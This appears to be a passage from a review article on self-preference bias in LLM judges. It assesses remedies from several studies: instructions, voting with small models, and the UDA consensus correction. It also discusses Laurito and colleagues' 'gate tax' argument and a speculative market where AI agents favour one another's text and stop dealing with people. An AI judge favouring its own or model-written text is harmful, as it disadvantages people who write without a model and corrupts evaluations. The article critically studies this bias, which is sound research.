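On the last two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level between two people, compared with 88% on task quality. An evaluator who saw only the middle column could not tell that the judges agreed less with people.

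Averaging the five judges brought their ratings considerably closer to people's. Correlation with the mean of two people's ratings rose from 0.29 for one judge to 0.41 for five on hallucinations, and from 0.25 to 0.38 on linguistic acceptability. These correlations are approximate, converted from the angles the paper reports. A third person's ratings reached 0.44 and 0.43. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of these judges would reach only about 0.43 and 0.40, still below the third person. The comparison also favors the panel, because averaging several people would raise their agreement too.

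Mukherjee and colleagues found no family preference in their other benchmark, on community health advice. Two of the three models that wrote the answers, Sarvam-M and a Qwen3 model, also served as judges. The researchers measured how much higher a judge scored its family's answers than other answers to the same question, then subtracted the same figure for people and for the remaining judges. The difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations (p ≥ 0.58).

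The test covers only two families, and the ratings were noisy. On average, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with another judge's and 0.09 with people's. If the largest difference also had the smallest p-value, the data would still be compatible with a premium of about 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers point out that the three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. But the only pair they count as same-family was the fourth most similar of about 90, so family may still matter.

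### An instruction and two small voters

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies on judges that preferred their own CV summaries to those written by people. First, they instructed the judges to focus on the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written each summary. Second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no preference for their own summaries after controls.

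| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

On this scale, 30% means the judge's own summary won about 65 times in 100. Xu and colleagues present both remedies as ways to disrupt self-recognition, but they didn't measure recognition before or after applying them.

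The instruction concerns whether an AI wrote the text, not whether the judge wrote it. A judge could follow it by giving less weight to the usual features of AI prose, which would weaken a general preference for AI text without changing what the judge recognises.

A similar instruction didn't prevent self-preference in newer models. Ansari and colleagues told eight judges not to infer which model had written an answer, and all eight still favoured their own. When the researchers labelled the answers with the models' names on 200 questions, the average premium fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. If doubt about authorship had been limiting the preference, the names should have raised the premium. But seeing the names may also lead a judge to correct for bias, so this is only modest evidence against recognition as the cause.

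The small voters probably work mostly by adding noise. Authorship and the measured features of the text explained almost nothing about their choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.005 and 0.059, compared with about 0.9 for the three large judges). Suppose, then, that the small models choose without regard to content. When they agree, they outvote the large judge, and their choice favours neither text on average because the order is random. When they disagree, the large judge decides. If they agree in a share q of the pairs:

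remaining preference = original preference × (1 − q)

Two small models picking at random would agree half the time, which would cut GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 41%. They would agree more often if they tended to pick the same position. Agreement of 63% would give the published 30% for GPT-4o, and agreement of 71% and 60% would give the published figures for Llama and DeepSeek-V3, respectively. This arithmetic is approximate because the published percentages come from a regression, but they could arise without any change in self-recognition.

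This kind of noise also makes verdicts less sensitive to real differences between candidates. With q at 63%, replacing a large judge that picks the better summary 90% of the time with a panel would lower that rate to about 65%. Xu and colleagues don't report how accurate the judges are after either remedy. They could check for this loss of accuracy by adding pairs in which people agree that one summary is clearly better, since a remedy that removes only bias should not change those verdicts.

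A panel of the three large judges would avoid the noise. But each of them strongly prefers its own summaries to human-written ones, and at least one, GPT-4o, favors another model's summaries even more than its own. The panel would therefore probably keep most of the preference for model text.

### Pulling judges towards their consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects judges without human ratings. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged pairs of one another's answers. The method converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system in which an unexpected win earns more points than an expected one. A small neural network then adjusted how much each verdict counted. Its inputs included how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same question. It was trained to bring every judge's ratings closer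 to the average of all ten.

On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. It also greatly reduced the judges' bias towards their own text. Before the correction, they rated their own answers anywhere from 21% lower to 56% higher than the other judges did, and afterwards from 15% lower to 4% higher. But the plain average of the ten uncorrected judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, so a typical judge corrected by UDA still agrees with people less than the panel UDA learns from.

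A shared preference would survive the correction. In the simplified model that Zhang and colleagues use to justify the method, each judge's bias moves part of the way to the average bias:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias

Suppose two judges add 2 points to model-written text and a third adds none, so the average bias is 1.33 points. With α at 0.25, their biases become 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The average is still 1.33, and the judge that had no bias now favours model-written text.

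Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. They also found that judges can agree more with each other while agreeing less with people. When they removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the spread fell even further, by 66.2%, but the correlation with people dropped to 0.510, below where it started. All the answers in their data came from models, so nobody has tested what UDA does to human text.

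A panel whose judges share a preference needs an outside reference to correct it. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend showing judges examples that people have rated. On the health benchmark, a trained version of Sarvam-M with such examples in its prompt reached a correlation of 0.184 with people's ratings, which is still weak, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 and an average of 0.081 for three untrained models. Rewriting every text in one style reduced some judges' preference for their own answers, but to hide the difference between human and model prose, a model would have to rewrite the human text too.

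### What is left for people who write without a model

Using a mixed panel of models as judges dilutes each judge's preference for its own text or its family's text. But if the judges all prefer model-written text in general, people who write without a model are still at a disadvantage to anyone who uses one.

Laurito and colleagues base their "gate tax" argument on that remaining disadvantage. They expect companies and institutions to use models to sort large numbers of applications, offers and proposals. The tax would harm even the people who could afford it, since they would be paying only because of a flaw in the judging model. If everyone paid, nobody would gain an advantage, but the cost would remain.

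Laurito and colleagues add that the burden might be heaviest for those least able to pay. If judges are partly reacting to signs of class, nationality or race in human prose, they would give lower scores to writing by people who tend to have the least access to good models. Lost opportunities could also accumulate, since a person who earns less has less to invest in the next attempt.

The size of the tax depends on how good a model must be for the judges to prefer its text. In the product experiment, the judges only slightly favoured descriptions by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. They more strongly favoured descriptions by the other three models, two of which, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, are open-weight models that anyone can download. This suggests that the financial cost could be low. People would still have to know that they need a model and be able to use it well, and some will not want a model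 to write for them.

Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which companies keep the best models private and AI agents trade on their own behalf. Agents that prefer one another's text might gradually stop dealing with people, who could no longer pay to use those models. The experiments tested single choices between two texts, so they offer little evidence about such a market. Economic theory also leaves open whether such a bias would last. Laurito and colleagues cite a classic model in which perfect competition removes the effect of biased employers over time, and later ones in which market friction allows it to persist.
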